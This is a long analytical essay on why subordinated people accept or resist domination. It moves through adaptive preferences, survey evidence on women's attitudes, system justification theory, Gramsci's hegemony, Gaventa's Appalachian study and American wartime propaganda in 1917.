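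Schooling seems to have made people more politically active in Dahomey, the French colony that is now Benin. Leonard Wantchekon and colleagues (2015) compared pupils of the colony's first schools with people from similar nearby villages that had no school. The former pupils were considerably more likely to join or campaign for political parties. They were also richer and knew more people, which may explain their political activity more than the lessons do.

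The French had given citizenship to very few Africans, apart from the inhabitants of four old coastal towns in Senegal. Blaise Diagne, who became the first African deputy in the French parliament in 1914, helped to recruit soldiers in the First World War, hoping to win citizenship for more Africans in return. The authorities accepted his help but then approved hardly any applications for citizenship. After the Second World War, Lamine Guèye and Félix Houphouët-Boigny, both educated in French schools, entered parliament and helped to abolish the *indigénat*, forced labour and the status of colonial subject, all in 1946. These reforms gave Africans a larger place in the French republic, much as the civilizing mission had promised, and Mann notes that they were not a step towards independence at the time.

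In August 1942 the Congress demanded that the British leave India at once. Jawaharlal Nehru, one of its leaders, had studied at Harrow and Cambridge and came very close to Macaulay's ideal. The government jailed him the next morning and used more than fifty battalions to put down the protests that followed.

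## Women's subordination and adaptive preferences

Unlike most colonial officials, husbands lived with the people they ruled. In *The Subjection of Women* (1869), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that this closeness made nearly all men want a willing wife rather than a frightened one. "Men do not want solely the obedience of women, they want their sentiments," he wrote. He thought men had used the whole of women's education to secure those sentiments, by teaching girls from their earliest years to submit and to live for others.

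When Mill wrote, an English husband owned his wife's wages, and a wife who left him could lose her children. Women also had little chance to find out what other women thought, because a wife was watched at home by one of the men she would have had to resist, whereas slaves could talk in their quarters at night. Mill concluded that nobody could know what women were really like while they had only lived in this relation to men.

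### The fox and the grapes

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster used the fable of a fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster called a preference adaptive when a person forms it by unknowingly giving up a wish they cannot fulfil. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that he saw this as a reaction to the discomfort of wanting something out of reach. He did not include the preferences of people who deliberately train themselves to want less, as a Stoic might.

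A fox who can't reach sweet grapes and calls them sour is mistaken about the grapes. If he instead admits they are sweet but stops wanting them, he has made no mistake, even though he stopped wanting them because they were out of reach. Elster was criticizing the utilitarian view that a good society is one that satisfies people's wishes. By that standard, fencing off the vineyard does the fox no harm, since he doesn't want the grapes.

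In the fable of the fox and the grapes, one way to test whether the fox is indifferent to the grapes because they are out of reach is to lower the vine. If he eats them, his indifference depended on the height. If he still refuses, he may just dislike grapes, or he may be refusing out of a habit that formed when he couldn't reach them.

### Sen's widows and Nussbaum's villagers

Nussbaum and the Indian economist Amartya Sen extended the idea to people who had never expected to have what they lacked. Elster's fox wants the grapes at first, but a girl who has never met a woman who can read may not think of wanting to read. Sen worried that if economists judged how well people live by how satisfied they are, they would conclude that a badly deprived woman who had learned to be content needed nothing.

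Sen's best-known example, in *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), comes from a health survey of Singur, near Calcutta, in 1944, the year after famine struck Bengal. Lal and Seal (1949) published it as *General rural health survey, Singur Health Centre, 1944*. Among widowers, 48.5 per cent said they were ill or in "indifferent" health, but only 2.5 per cent of widows did. On indifferent health alone, the figures were 45.6 per cent of widowers and no widows at all. Widows were among the most deprived people in rural India, so Sen thought they reported less ill health because they had come to accept it as normal, not because they were healthier.

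The figures are good evidence that the two groups described their health differently, but Sen's comparison includes only what people said. Some widows may have known they were ill and hidden it from an official, and sons may have answered for others. The groups may also have differed in age and health. Hindu widowers could easily remarry, while widows usually could not, so the men who remained widowers may have included more of the old and sick. Oddly, not one widow called her health indifferent, which raises doubts about how the interviewers filled in their forms.

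Sen later used a comparison that is easier to check. In *Health: perception versus observation* (2002), he noted that people in the Indian state of Kerala reported far more illness than people in the state of Bihar, although they lived much longer. Longer lives bring more chronic disease, which may explain part of the difference in reported illness, but Bihar's death rates show that its people were not simply healthier. Sen's explanation was that schools and clinics teach people to recognise illness, which is plausible but applies to men as much as to women.

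Nussbaum's examples in *Women and Human Development* (2000) come from women she met in India. In a desert district of Andhra Pradesh, severely malnourished women with no reliable clean water did not consider their condition unhealthy until they learned otherwise through a government programme. They then petitioned local officials for clean water, electricity and a health visitor. This case comes closer to meeting Elster's test than that of Sen's widows, because the women's demands changed after they received new information. But the programme also brought them together and gave them officials to petition, so some may have been voicing an old complaint for the first time.

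Nussbaum concluded that governments should secure certain opportunities for everyone, including health, schooling, bodily safety and a political voice, whether or not people ask for them. But she did not want governments to make people use them, so someone with plenty of food could still fast, and a woman with the right to vote could choose not to vote.

### The Massachusetts referendum of 1895

Massachusetts had let women vote for school committees since 1879. In 1895 its legislature put a non-binding question to everyone with that right, men and women: "Is it expedient that municipal suffrage be granted to women?" Mount Holyoke College's *Activism in the 1920s* puts the number of eligible women at nearly 600,000. About 23,000 of them, or 4 per cent, voted, and they favoured the proposal by 22,204 to 861. That was 96 per cent in favour, compared with 32 per cent of the men who voted, according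 to the Massachusetts Historical Society's *Campaigning against Suffrage*. Counting both sexes, the proposal lost by 187,837 votes to 109,174, according to Ballotpedia's *1895 ballot measures*.

*Acton Women's 1895 Vote* (Acton Historical Society, 2016) recounts that both sides claimed the women's vote as a victory. Suffragists pointed to the 96 per cent, and their opponents to the women who had stayed at home. From the ballots alone, support among eligible women could have been anywhere from about 4 per cent, if all the women who stayed at home opposed the proposal, to more than 99 per cent, if they all supported it.

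The women who organised against suffrage had urged others to stay away from the polls. According to the National Park Service's *Anti-Suffrage in Massachusetts*, they announced beforehand that women's silence would mean "opposition or indifference". This let them count every absent woman on their side. Staying away also spared their supporters the awkwardness of registering to vote against women's suffrage, although a few women in Concord did so.

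Supporters had reasons to stay at home too. The suffragist Henry Blackwell complained in *Objections to Woman Suffrage Answered* (1896) that women had to apply for registration again every year. Only 10,000 to 20,000 usually registered for school elections, so turnout in the referendum was high by comparison. Blackwell added that often fewer than half of men voted in state and local elections, and that nobody took this as proof that men did not want the vote. Some suffragists favoured a boycott because the result would not be binding. Registering may also have taken some courage, since a local newspaper called the women who registered in South Acton "five brave ladies". A woman who stayed at home might have thought politics improper for her sex, thought the referendum pointless, feared what her husband would say, or been content as she was.

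Some women's opposition to suffrage was certainly sincere. By 1916 the women's anti-suffrage association in Massachusetts had 36,761 members, well above the number of women who had voted yes in the state's 1895 suffrage referendum. Its founders came from rich old Boston families. They ran charities, wrote petitions and eventually spoke before the legislature. Because they knew what public life was like, they are poor examples of people who stop wanting what they cannot have. According to the National Park Service, their arguments often reflected a fear that immigrant, working-class and non-white women would gain as much say as they had. Women whose husbands sat in the legislature already had some influence, and they stood to lose part of it if everyone could vote.

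Male voters rejected women's suffrage again in 1915. Bernbaum (1916), in *Anti-Suffrage Essays*, attributed this partly to men's discovery that nine in ten women did not want the vote. He complained that suffragists called these women "unenlightened", which men took as an insult to their wives and mothers. Polsby later made much the same complaint about theorists of false consciousness. But Bernbaum counted indifference as disbelief in suffrage and assumed that a woman who felt oppressed would say so. In 1895, a Concord newspaper had listed among wives' privileges that the law excused a misdemeanour a wife committed in her husband's presence, because it presumed that he had coerced her.

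American women won the vote nationally in 1920. Officials did not usually count men's and women's ballots separately, but Corder and Wolbrecht's *Counting Women's Ballots* (2016) estimates that about 36 per cent of eligible women in ten states voted that November, compared with 68 per cent of men. This was a presidential election a generation later, so it cannot show what the women who did not vote in 1895 had wanted. But it suggests that the 4 per cent turnout in 1895 was a poor measure of how many women would vote once they had a secure right to do so. The gap between the sexes also suggests that old norms outlasted the law. One former opponent in Boston, who said "I didn't believe in suffrage, but it's come," voted as a matter of duty.

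### When a husband may beat his wife

Many governments in poorer countries run Demographic and Health Surveys with a largely standard questionnaire. Interviewers ask whether a husband is justified in hitting or beating his wife for reasons such as burning the food, neglecting the children or going out without telling him. In India's survey of 2019–21, 45 per cent of women and 44 per cent of men accepted at least one reason. The figures were 43 per cent of women and 35 per cent of men in Kenya in 2022, and 63 and 28 per cent in Ethiopia in 2016. Among Indian women, acceptance ranged from about 15 per cent in Himachal Pradesh to 84 per cent in Telangana, one of the country's richer states.

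These answers seem to fit Scott's thick false consciousness, in which people accept the values that justify their subordination, though a woman who says that a beating is justified may mean only that her neighbours would think so. Kathryn Yount and colleagues (2013) gave randomly chosen women in rural Bangladesh different versions of the questions. Women were less likely to justify a beating when the wording made clear that the wife had not meant to do wrong. Many seem to have assumed that the wife in the standard version was at fault. They still accepted a husband's right to punish, but more narrowly than the headline figures suggest.

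Schooling can change whether women accept domestic violence. Willa Friedman and colleagues (2016) studied a Kenyan programme that had offered scholarships to the highest-scoring girls in randomly chosen primary schools. Girls from those schools were later less likely to accept domestic violence than girls from schools that were not chosen. They were also less willing to accept political authority, but no more confident that they could influence politics.

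Television may have a similar effect. Robert Jensen and Emily Oster (2009) surveyed women in 180 Indian villages over three years, during which 21 of the villages got cable. Within a year or two of getting it, women there accepted wife-beating in fewer situations. The soap operas they watched often showed educated city women with jobs. Cable was not randomly assigned, but attitudes in the villages that got it had not been changing faster beforehand. It is harder to rule out that viewers had learned which answers an educated interviewer would like.

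### Bargains

The political philosopher Serene Khader argues in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) and later articles that outsiders find adaptive preferences far too readily, often mistaking a trade-off for a distorted desire. For example, a mother may know that genital cutting is dangerous and wish that nobody did it, but still have her daughter cut because men where they live will not marry an uncut woman and an unmarried woman has no way to earn a living. Telling her again about the danger would not help, because she is choosing the less bad of two futures for her daughter.

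Deniz Kandiyoti's *Bargaining with Patriarchy* (1988) described a bargain that lasted much of a woman's life. In parts of Asia, the Middle East and North Africa, a bride joined her husband's household as its lowest member and served his mother. If she had sons, she could later command daughters-in-law of her own. An older woman who had served her mother-in-law therefore had good reason to defend the system against reformers, who would abolish this authority just as she was due to gain it. Ambedkar's graded inequality among castes worked similarly, except that a wife could expect to rise with age.

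Khader keeps the idea of adaptive preferences but reserves it for preferences that damage a person's basic well-being, that formed under bad conditions, and that the person would probably give up under better ones. She also thinks such preferences seldom shape a person's whole character. A woman who believes she should eat last may still fight hard for her children's schooling, so it is a mistake to treat her as unable to judge her own life.

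Nussbaum can accept most of this. A sensible bargain may still be unjust, and the opportunities on her list would improve the mother's options whatever the mother believes. But she also insists that some women have absorbed the idea that they have no rights to claim. She describes Vasanti, a woman in Ahmedabad whose husband drank and beat her. For years Vasanti seems to have thought that abuse was painful but part of a woman's lot. Vasanti's case also supports Khader, because she had no property and would have had nowhere to go if her brothers had not taken her in.

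The disagreement matters most for deciding what to do. If women put up with violence because they cannot afford to leave, wages, property rights and shelters should quickly change what they do. If they think they deserve it, they may stay even when they could leave safely. The Kenyan and Indian studies suggest that beliefs have some effect apart from material constraints, but both measured what women said about violence, not whether they escaped it.

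### Do the disadvantaged defend the system most?

Elster attributed the fox's change of mind to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs or wishes conflict. In 1994 the psychologists John Jost and Mahzarin Banaji proposed system justification theory to explain how people come to support arrangements that harm them. According to the theory, people want to think well of themselves, their group and their society. These wishes are compatible for people at the top, but people at the bottom can think well of their society only by finding some reason why they belong there, and they may find it in unflattering stereotypes of their own group.

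Jost (1997) asked students at Yale to write down their thoughts on a topic and then say what the work was worth. The women valued their work at 18 per cent less than the men valued theirs, although independent judges found no difference in quality. The result resembles the sense of inferiority that Fanon and Memmi described in colonial subjects. But the women may only have been naming the pay they were used to, or trying not to seem greedy.

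In 2003 Jost and three colleagues went further, arguing that if dissonance drives people to defend their society, those who suffer most under that society have the most discomfort to relieve and may defend it more than the privileged do. In American surveys, they found that poorer respondents were more likely than richer ones to think large pay differences were necessary to make people work hard. They also found that poorer Latinos trusted the government more than richer Latinos did.

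Larger tests have mostly contradicted this. Mark Brandt (2013), in *Do the disadvantaged legitimize the social system?*, used two long-running American surveys and the World Values Survey, with 151,794 respondents in all. On average, disadvantaged people saw the system as less legitimate than others did, or about equally legitimate. Brandt, Kuppens and colleagues (2020), in *Subjective status and perceived legitimacy across countries*, surveyed 12,788 people in 30 countries and found that those who placed themselves higher in society considered it more legitimate. They tested eight conditions that might reverse this pattern, including inequality, civil liberties and a belief that the hierarchy is stable, and found that some weakened it but none reversed it.

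Survey questions about fairness can also mislead. Zimmerman and Reyna (2013), in *The Meaning and Role of Ideology in System Justification and Resistance*, found that Americans of every rank endorsed their society's ideals more as how things should be than as how they are. Low-status people were more likely to notice the gap between the ideals and reality, and to be dissatisfied. A poor man who agrees that hard work should bring success may therefore be criticising his country for falling short of that ideal.

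Defenders of the theory reply that they predicted the effect only under some conditions, such as when people are not thinking about their own or their group's interests. They also object that trust in government is a poor measure of what people think about the particular hierarchy that holds them down. Data from New Zealand offer some support for this second objection. Asian and Pacific Islander respondents there rated relations between ethnic groups as fairer than European respondents did, but were no more favourable to the political system as a whole. However, many were immigrants or the children of immigrants, and may have been comparing New Zealand with another country. Māori, whose land the colonists took, supported the political system least.

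Jost has also argued that the theory does not depend on the bold claim, only on disadvantaged people supporting the system more than their interests would lead one to expect. Brandt's results leave this possible. If 70 per cent of the rich and 55 per cent of the poor called their society fair, the poor would be more critical, but most of them would still be defending it. The weaker claim is hard to disprove, however, because it is difficult to say how much support their interests should produce.

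People low in society may also support the system for reasons other than a need to relieve dissonance. Brandt and colleagues found that, among people who placed themselves low in society, those who believed in social mobility tended to see the system as more legitimate. This fits the exception Scott made for people with a real chance of rising. Whether these respondents were deceived depends on how often people like them rise.

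## Workers under capitalism and Gramsci's theory of hegemony

Karl Marx expected industrial workers to overthrow capitalism because factories would bring them together and make their common interests clear. But in 1917 revolutionaries took power in Russia, where most people were peasants, and Marxists waited in vain for the richer countries of Western Europe to follow. Volunteer militias crushed a communist rising in Berlin in January 1919 and helped destroy a short-lived soviet republic in Bavaria that spring.

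Italy seemed close to revolution in September 1920, when about half a million workers occupied their factories. Antonio Gramsci, a socialist journalist in Turin, had argued that workers' councils in the car plants could become the basis of a new state. The prime minister, Giovanni Giolitti, refused to send in troops. He pressed employers to raise wages and promised a law giving unions some oversight of firms. The main union federation then voted against turning the occupations into a revolution, with delegates representing about 591,000 members against and 410,000 in favor. The workers returned to their jobs, the promised law never passed, and over the next two years Fascist squads burned down union offices.

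Gramsci at first blamed the Socialist Party for failing to lead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Antonio Gramsci* recounts that by 1926 he had come to think that rulers in advanced capitalist countries had "political and organizational reserves" that Russia's rulers had lacked. Mussolini's police arrested him that November, and a court later sentenced him to more than twenty years in prison. Between 1929 and 1935 he filled about three thousand pages with notes, many of them about what those reserves were. His readers still disagree about what he meant, partly because he wrote under censorship and never prepared the notes for publication.

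### Trenches behind the state

Gramsci's answer began with civil society: schools, churches, newspapers, private associations and other bodies outside the government proper. These were weak in Russia, so revolutionaries who captured the state controlled nearly everything, but in Western Europe they were strong enough to hold society together when the government was in trouble.

Gramsci compared politics to the First World War in notes such as "Political Struggle and Military War" (in *Selections from the Prison Notebooks*, 1971). A bombardment could seem to have destroyed the enemy's defences when it had destroyed only the outer edge, and the advancing soldiers then met trenches that still worked. Gramsci thought an economic crisis did much the same to a Western state. He argued that revolutionaries there had to begin with a war of position, in which they slowly won support within civil society,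 before they attempted a war of manoeuvre, a direct assault on the government.

Russian Marxists had used the word "hegemony" for the workers' leadership of allied classes, such as the peasants. Gramsci applied it to ruling classes too. A class has hegemony when other classes largely accept its leadership, so it needs force mainly when their consent fails.

In Gramsci's theory, intellectuals organise workers' consent to capitalist rule. He used the word "intellectual" for anyone whose work is to instruct or direct other people, including managers, engineers, officials and priests. Organic intellectuals grow out of a particular class and turn its way of working into general principles, as a factory manager does when he presents efficiency as a rule for life. Workers could produce their own organic intellectuals, and Gramsci believed his newspaper in Turin had begun to train some. Priests and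 philosophers, whom he called traditional intellectuals, owed their prestige to an older society, but a ruling class could still win them over. In his view, the liberal philosopher Benedetto Croce had helped keep radical young southern Italians from siding with the peasants.

These people worked on common sense, Gramsci's name for the mixture of religion, folklore and practical knowledge that most people take for permanent truth. He thought it tended to make people resigned, but he also found in it a "healthy nucleus" of realism that organisers could build on. He described workers as having a contradictory consciousness, because the opinions they had absorbed from others often conflicted with what they did. A man might say that strikers are greedy and that people get what they deserve, yet refuse to work faster than the slowest man at his bench. Unlike the slaves who prayed in secret for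 freedom, he isn't hiding anything. He holds both views, and Gramsci thought the conflict could leave people unable to act at all.

### A bargain with soldiers behind it

Consent in this sense is much weaker than conviction, and rulers have to make concessions to get it. Gramsci wrote that a leading class must take account of the interests of the people it leads and give up some of its own immediate gains, though never the basis of its power. In November 1918, within a week of the Kaiser's fall, German employers made such a sacrifice when they recognised the trade unions and agreed to an eight-hour day, but kept their factories. Gramsci also gave force a role, describing the state as "hegemony protected by the armour of coercion". Two months after the employers' agreement, militiamen murdered Rosa Luxemburg and Karl Liebknecht, the leaders of the communist movement in Berlin.

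Gramsci believed that some ruling classes never achieved hegemony. The businessmen of northern Italy had never won over the southern peasants, and he saw Fascism as a way to preserve by force the power they could not keep through leadership. Guha's account of British India as dominance without hegemony builds on this distinction, whereas Genovese borrowed the idea of hegemony to explain how slaveholders ruled.

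Anderson, in *The Antinomies of Antonio Gramsci*, finds that Gramsci was inconsistent about where force and consent come from. Gramsci sometimes placed consent in civil society and force in the state, and sometimes placed force and consent in each. Anderson objects that the state produces much of the consent in Western countries, because elections persuade people that they govern themselves. He compares force to the gold that once gave paper money its value, though people seldom asked to see it.

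These inconsistencies make the theory hard to test. A follower of Gramsci can explain a quiet factory by consent, a strike by the limits of consent, and a massacre of strikers by the coercion that backs it up. But Gramsci's point about concessions leads to the prediction that workers will become less willing to accept a ruling class's leadership when that class stops making concessions.

The political scientist Adam Przeworski developed part of Gramsci's theory in *Capitalism and Social Democracy* (1985), arguing that workers consent to capitalism only while employers invest enough of their profits to raise future wages. Even workers who would be better off under socialism might sensibly vote against it, because investment would collapse during the transition. Suppose a worker earns 100 a year under capitalism and would earn 130 under socialism, but only 60 a year during a ten-year transition.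 If she has twenty working years left, she would earn 2,000 under capitalism and 1,900 by switching to socialism. With thirty years left, she would gain from the switch. The older worker can therefore accept capitalism without being deceived or believing that her employer deserves his profits.

### Who believed the ruling ideas?

Many later Marxists put more weight on persuasion than on this bargain. In 1980 the sociologists Nicholas Abercrombie, Stephen Hill and Bryan Turner attacked what they called the dominant ideology thesis, which they attributed to Gramsci among others. According to the thesis, a dominant set of beliefs benefits the ruling class, and schools, churches and other institutions spread it so effectively that the lower classes accept their position. Abercrombie and his colleagues agreed that such beliefs had existed in earlier periods and had benefited rulers, but denied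 that the beliefs had done so by persuading workers and peasants.

Mount (1985), in *How to stay on top*, quotes an account of the Middle Ages in which the rural poor "did not attend church regularly, did not hear the sermons" and knew little of Christian doctrine. The preachers they did listen to condemned selfish nobles and greedy clergy. The Church's teaching was more useful to landowners, because its rules on marriage, chastity and legitimate birth helped them pass an estate intact to one undisputed heir. On this view, religion supported feudalism by keeping order within the lords' own families.

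Historians have since given reasons to doubt both parts of this argument. Eamon Duffy showed in *The Stripping of the Altars* (1992) that ordinary people in late medieval England spent freely on their parish churches and religious guilds. Jack Goody argued in 1983 that the Church's bans on adoption and on marriage between cousins often left families without heirs, which helped move their land to the Church. But devout peasants did not necessarily accept their lords. In the English revolt of 1381, the priest John Ball asked who had been a gentleman when Adam dug and Eve spun. The rebels killed landlords' officials and burned the records of what they owed, but they also swore loyalty to the king.

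According to Abercrombie and his colleagues, a new creed of individual effort and free markets helped British manufacturers displace the old belief in natural ranks in the nineteenth century, but made little impression on working-class culture. In a 1978 article summarised in *Ideology and Classes*, Abercrombie and Turner asked how churches could have given workers the "opium of the masses" when workers did not attend them. The official report on the 1851 religious census supports them. It estimated that more than five million people in England and Wales who could have gone to a service on census Sunday stayed away, and it singled out urban labourers. In 1842, more than three million people signed a petition by the Chartists, who wanted the vote for all men.

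Mount, a conservative who welcomed the book's conclusion, thought its evidence embarrassingly thin. He complained that it drew conclusions about nineteenth-century workers from sources such as a single study of trade union leaders in Edinburgh. Empty pews and petitions show only that workers were dissatisfied with the Church and Parliament. Many Chartists who demanded the vote had no objection to private property.

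After 1945, schools and television could reach almost everyone. Edward Herman and Noam Chomsky's propaganda model later described how American news organisations spread elite views. But Abercrombie and his colleagues thought the dominant class in postwar Britain no longer had one set of beliefs to spread. Owners of small firms often opposed what multinational companies and state industries wanted, and governments that defended private enterprise also ran a welfare state.

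Surveys offer better evidence for this period than church attendance does for earlier ones. In 1970 the sociologist Michael Mann reviewed British and American studies of what people thought about their societies. He found that middle-class people agreed with one another more than working-class people did. Workers often supported radical statements about matters close to their own lives, or about the power of big business, but more conservative ones about abstract political principles. Mann concluded that workers' compliance depended more on their lack of consistent values than on shared beliefs. These answers fit Gramsci's idea of contradictory consciousness much better than they fit a unified belief in capitalism. However, workers who answered inconsistently may not have thought about abstract questions before.

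### The dull compulsion of earning a living

If most workers did not believe in the system, something else must have kept them at work. Abercrombie and his colleagues used Marx's phrase for it, "the dull compulsion of economic relations". People without land or savings need wages to eat, so they must take a job on terms that someone else sets. Their rent is due every week whatever they think of their landlord. A person who stops work alone goes hungry, and a strike works only if enough others join.

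They also thought workers had won real benefits, including the vote, the welfare state and higher wages. They argued that Marxists who treated affluence as a form of manipulation were playing with words, because "a washing machine is a machine for washing clothes." Like Scott, they distinguished complying with a system from approving of it.

Margaret Thatcher's government, which came to power in 1979 and openly promoted private enterprise and self-reliance, offered a partial test of the book's conclusions. Hill wrote a decade after its publication that these years appeared to challenge them. Yet the British Social Attitudes survey found that the share of people who wanted higher taxes and more spending on health, education and social benefits rose from 32 per cent in 1983 to 50 per cent in 1987. On this question, at least, voters had moved away from Thatcher by the time she won her third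 election that year. Her party won only about 42 per cent of the vote, against a divided opposition.

The Swedish sociologist Göran Therborn agreed with much of this in *Conceptions of Subjectivity*, his reply to the book, accepting that dominant ideologies are usually full of contradictions and that subordinate classes keep ideas of their own. But he compared the thesis the three sociologists had destroyed to a balloon they had blown up themselves. Gramsci and Louis Althusser, a French Marxist they also criticised, had both written about struggles over ideas, which would make no sense if the ruling class had already won.

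Therborn's more important objection was that "dull compulsion" leaves out what workers believe. People who feel compelled to keep a job must have beliefs about what would happen if they left and whether anyone would join them in a strike. He thought his opponents had missed such beliefs because they treated ideology as a matter of right and wrong. In *The Ideology of Power and the Power of Ideology* (1980), he had argued that ideology also shapes what people think exists and what they think is possible. A defender of low wages can deny that anyone is poor. If that fails, he can say that the poor deserve it, or, as a last resort, that any attempt at change would make things worse. A worker who accepts only this last claim may work just as obediently as one who accepts all three.

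In *Determinacy and Indeterminacy in the Theory of Ideology*, Abercrombie, Hill and Turner describe Therborn's broader view, in which ideology both subjects people to a social order and equips them for their roles in it. They want him to specify the economy's part more exactly. This is reasonable, because either propaganda or losing a strike could convince workers that strikes fail. Therborn's argument shows that resignation involves beliefs, but not that rulers instilled those beliefs.

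### Gaventa's Appalachian valley

In the early 1970s, the political scientist John Gaventa tried to find out where such beliefs had come from in the Clear Fork Valley, a poor coal-mining area on the border of Kentucky and Tennessee. The American Association, a British-owned company, held most of the valley's land and coal, according to *Extending Gaventa*. In his book *Power and Powerlessness* (1980), Gaventa asks why people in such an unequal place seemed so quiet.

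Miners in the area had not always been quiet. In 1931 and 1932 they joined a strike led by a communist union. The authorities jailed organisers, the strikers went hungry, and the strike collapsed. Companies could also evict miners from their rented houses, and a blacklisted man might find no other employer nearby.

Gaventa, who was supervised by Lukes, argued that power had built up in stages. The company and its allies first won the open conflicts. Residents then expected to lose, so they stopped raising complaints for fear of losing a job or a house. Because they seldom acted together, they had little chance to learn how to organise or to discover that their neighbours shared their grievances. In time, their calculated silence became a habit, and they came to feel powerless even when they had some chance of success. This process reinforced itself without anyone having to persuade the miners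 that the company was good.

Gaventa could not measure this feeling directly, so he pieced together its history from interviews, newspapers, land and tax records, and the results of local and union elections. The union results look like striking evidence of acquiescence. In 1969 Joseph Yablonski challenged Tony Boyle, the autocratic president of the United Mine Workers, and the union district that included the valley voted overwhelmingly for Boyle. Three weeks later, gunmen murdered Yablonski, his wife and their daughter. Officials of the district had helped hire the killers. When the federal government supervised a new election in 1972, Boyle lost nationally but kept strong support in the district.

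These votes are uncertain evidence of what the miners believed, though. A court annulled the 1969 election because of fraud and other violations, so the original count is unreliable. Boyle had raised pensions shortly before that election, and retired miners, who could vote, may have feared losing the money. Others may have feared the men who had arranged the murders, or remembered what the union had won for them. The votes could therefore reflect gratitude or fear rather than the feeling of powerlessness that Gaventa described.

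Residents of the valley began to organize while Gaventa was there. With help from outsiders, including students, they set up health clinics and other community projects. Activists compared who owned the land with who paid taxes on it and found that large coal owners paid very little. In 1972 residents of several Tennessee counties founded Save Our Cumberland Mountains, which campaigned for fairer taxes and against strip mining, in which companies cut open the mountainside to reach the coal. Gaventa (2018) recalls in *Power and Powerlessness in an Appalachian Valley* that this group and a similar one in Kentucky grew out of research into land ownership and later spread across their states.

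If a few allies and some tax records could set off a campaign, residents had probably not come to think the company's power was just. It is harder to tell whether they had been too pessimistic about winning, because the outsiders brought money, skills and publicity as well as information. This help improved the residents' chances and may also have changed how they judged them. Gaventa took part in some of this work, which gave him unusual access but also a personal stake in the events he described.

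Scott criticised Gaventa for overlooking resistance that people hid from researchers as well as the company. Gaventa later accepted that asking only why people are quiet can make a researcher miss what they are doing. When he first visited, many homes displayed pictures of John F. Kennedy, Franklin Roosevelt or the union leader John L. Lewis. In 2016 about 80 per cent of voters in the four counties that contain the valley chose Donald Trump. Gaventa warned against taking this as proof that residents had accepted their poverty, because people in the same region were also running land trusts and fighting mining companies. In *Power and Just Transitions*, Gaventa and Schwartzman returned to the valley after coal's decline and found new forms of power alongside the old ones.

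### What is left of the theory

In *Ideology and Self-Emancipation*, Roberts (2024) dismisses as "worthless" the textbook version of the theory, in which the ruled stay quiet because they misunderstand their own interests. He keeps the approach developed from Gramsci through Althusser to Therborn, which studies how institutions and everyday practices shape what people do. The evidence on workers supports most of this judgment. Surveys and strikes give little sign that workers commonly believed capitalism was just, and wages, concessions and the risk of losing a job explain much of their compliance.

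The textbook version is partly right, because some workers did believe in the system. Britain's Conservatives regularly won about a third of the working-class vote in the decades after 1945. Some of these voters told interviewers that people from the upper classes were born to govern, but others said only that Conservatives managed the economy better. In Hume's terms, the first group held an opinion of right and the second an opinion of interest.

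Evidence from outside Britain also supports the claim that rulers believe ruling ideas more than the people they rule do. American slaveholders were shocked when trusted slaves left, and French officials in West Africa took the civilizing mission more seriously than did the men they sent to build roads. But rulers wrote far more down, so some of the apparent difference in belief may be due to more of their records surviving.

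Even so, an ideology that only the people at the top believe can help keep everyone else in place. Like La Boétie's tyrant, a mine owner needs intermediaries, such as managers to carry out an eviction and a sheriff to enforce it. They may find this easier if they think the owner is in the right, whether or not the evicted family agrees.

Gaventa's account of defeat is the most useful addition to Gramsci because it explains how people might become resigned without anyone successfully teaching them to be. After years of losing, miners may believe that nothing works, just as Bela, the tenant, thought her rent was unavoidable. They may then stay quiet even after the company can no longer evict them, until they see somebody win.

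## Manufactured consent in the United States

Miners in the Clear Fork Valley risked their jobs and houses by opposing the company. Americans who oppose their government have usually risked much less, because they can vote it out and read newspapers that criticise it. This makes their consent more credible, but they still depend on others for most of what they know about distant events.

In November 1916 voters re-elected Woodrow Wilson, whose supporters had campaigned on the slogan "He kept us out of war". Five months later Wilson asked Congress to declare war on Germany, and it did. Many Americans with German or Irish parents did not want to fight on Britain's side, and the government was about to draft their sons.

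### The Committee on Public Information

A week after war was declared, Wilson created the Committee on Public Information to win support for the war, and put the journalist George Creel in charge. Creel avoided the word "propaganda", which he thought the Germans had linked with lies. His final report for the committee (1920) lists some 6,000 press releases, 75 million pamphlets, and a paper sent twice a month to all 520,000 of the country's schoolteachers.

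The committee's volunteer speakers, the Four Minute Men, gave short talks in cinemas during intermissions. Bulletins from Washington gave them points to make and a sample speech, but each speaker wrote his own. Three prominent citizens, such as bankers, had to vouch for the head of each local branch. Audiences therefore heard the government's case from local people, often backed by the town's leading men.

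Creel gave totals of 75,000 speakers, 755,190 speeches and an audience of 314 million, or about three speeches heard per American. The committee had reports of only about 505,000 of these speeches and estimated the rest. History Matters, a teaching website, puts the number of speeches at over 7.5 million, but this looks like a misplaced decimal point. With the same total audience, it would mean an average of 42 listeners per speech rather than 416.

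Creel boasted that his staff had made one mistake in 6,000 releases. Yet in 1918 the committee published documents that supposedly showed that Lenin and Trotsky were German agents. The diplomat and historian George Kennan demonstrated in 1956 that the documents were forged.

Creel also insisted that no law backed his requests that newspapers keep quiet about such things as troop movements. But other laws restricted what Americans could say about the war. Under the Espionage Act of 1917, anyone who obstructed recruitment could face up to twenty years in prison, and the postmaster general used the act to keep antiwar papers out of the mail. In 1918 Congress also made it a crime to use "disloyal" or "abusive" language about the government, the flag or the uniform. Prosecutors brought about two thousand cases under these laws and won about half of them. Eugene Debs, who had received 6 per cent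 of the vote as the Socialist candidate for president in 1912, was sentenced to ten years in prison for a speech. Creel himself sat on the government's Censorship Board, and his committee ran a magazine advertisement asking readers to report anyone who "cries for peace".

Nobody ran scientific opinion polls in 1917, so it is hard to tell how many people the Committee on Public Information convinced. That November, an antiwar Socialist won about 22 per cent of the vote for mayor of New York. Some 24 million men registered for the draft, but by some estimates two or three million others did not. More than 20 million people bought bonds in the last loan drive of the war. The bond sales are weak evidence of enthusiasm, because volunteers kept lists of who had bought, and mobs sometimes put yellow paint on the houses of people who refused. Speeches, neighbours and the threat of prison all pressed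 people to support the war at the same time, and nobody has found a way to separate their effects.

### Lippmann and Bernays

The journalist Walter Lippmann had supported the war and written leaflets urging German soldiers to surrender. Jansen (2013) recounts in *Semantic Tyranny* that Wilson's propaganda and prosecution of dissenters disillusioned Lippmann, who spent the following years trying to understand how a democracy had allowed both.

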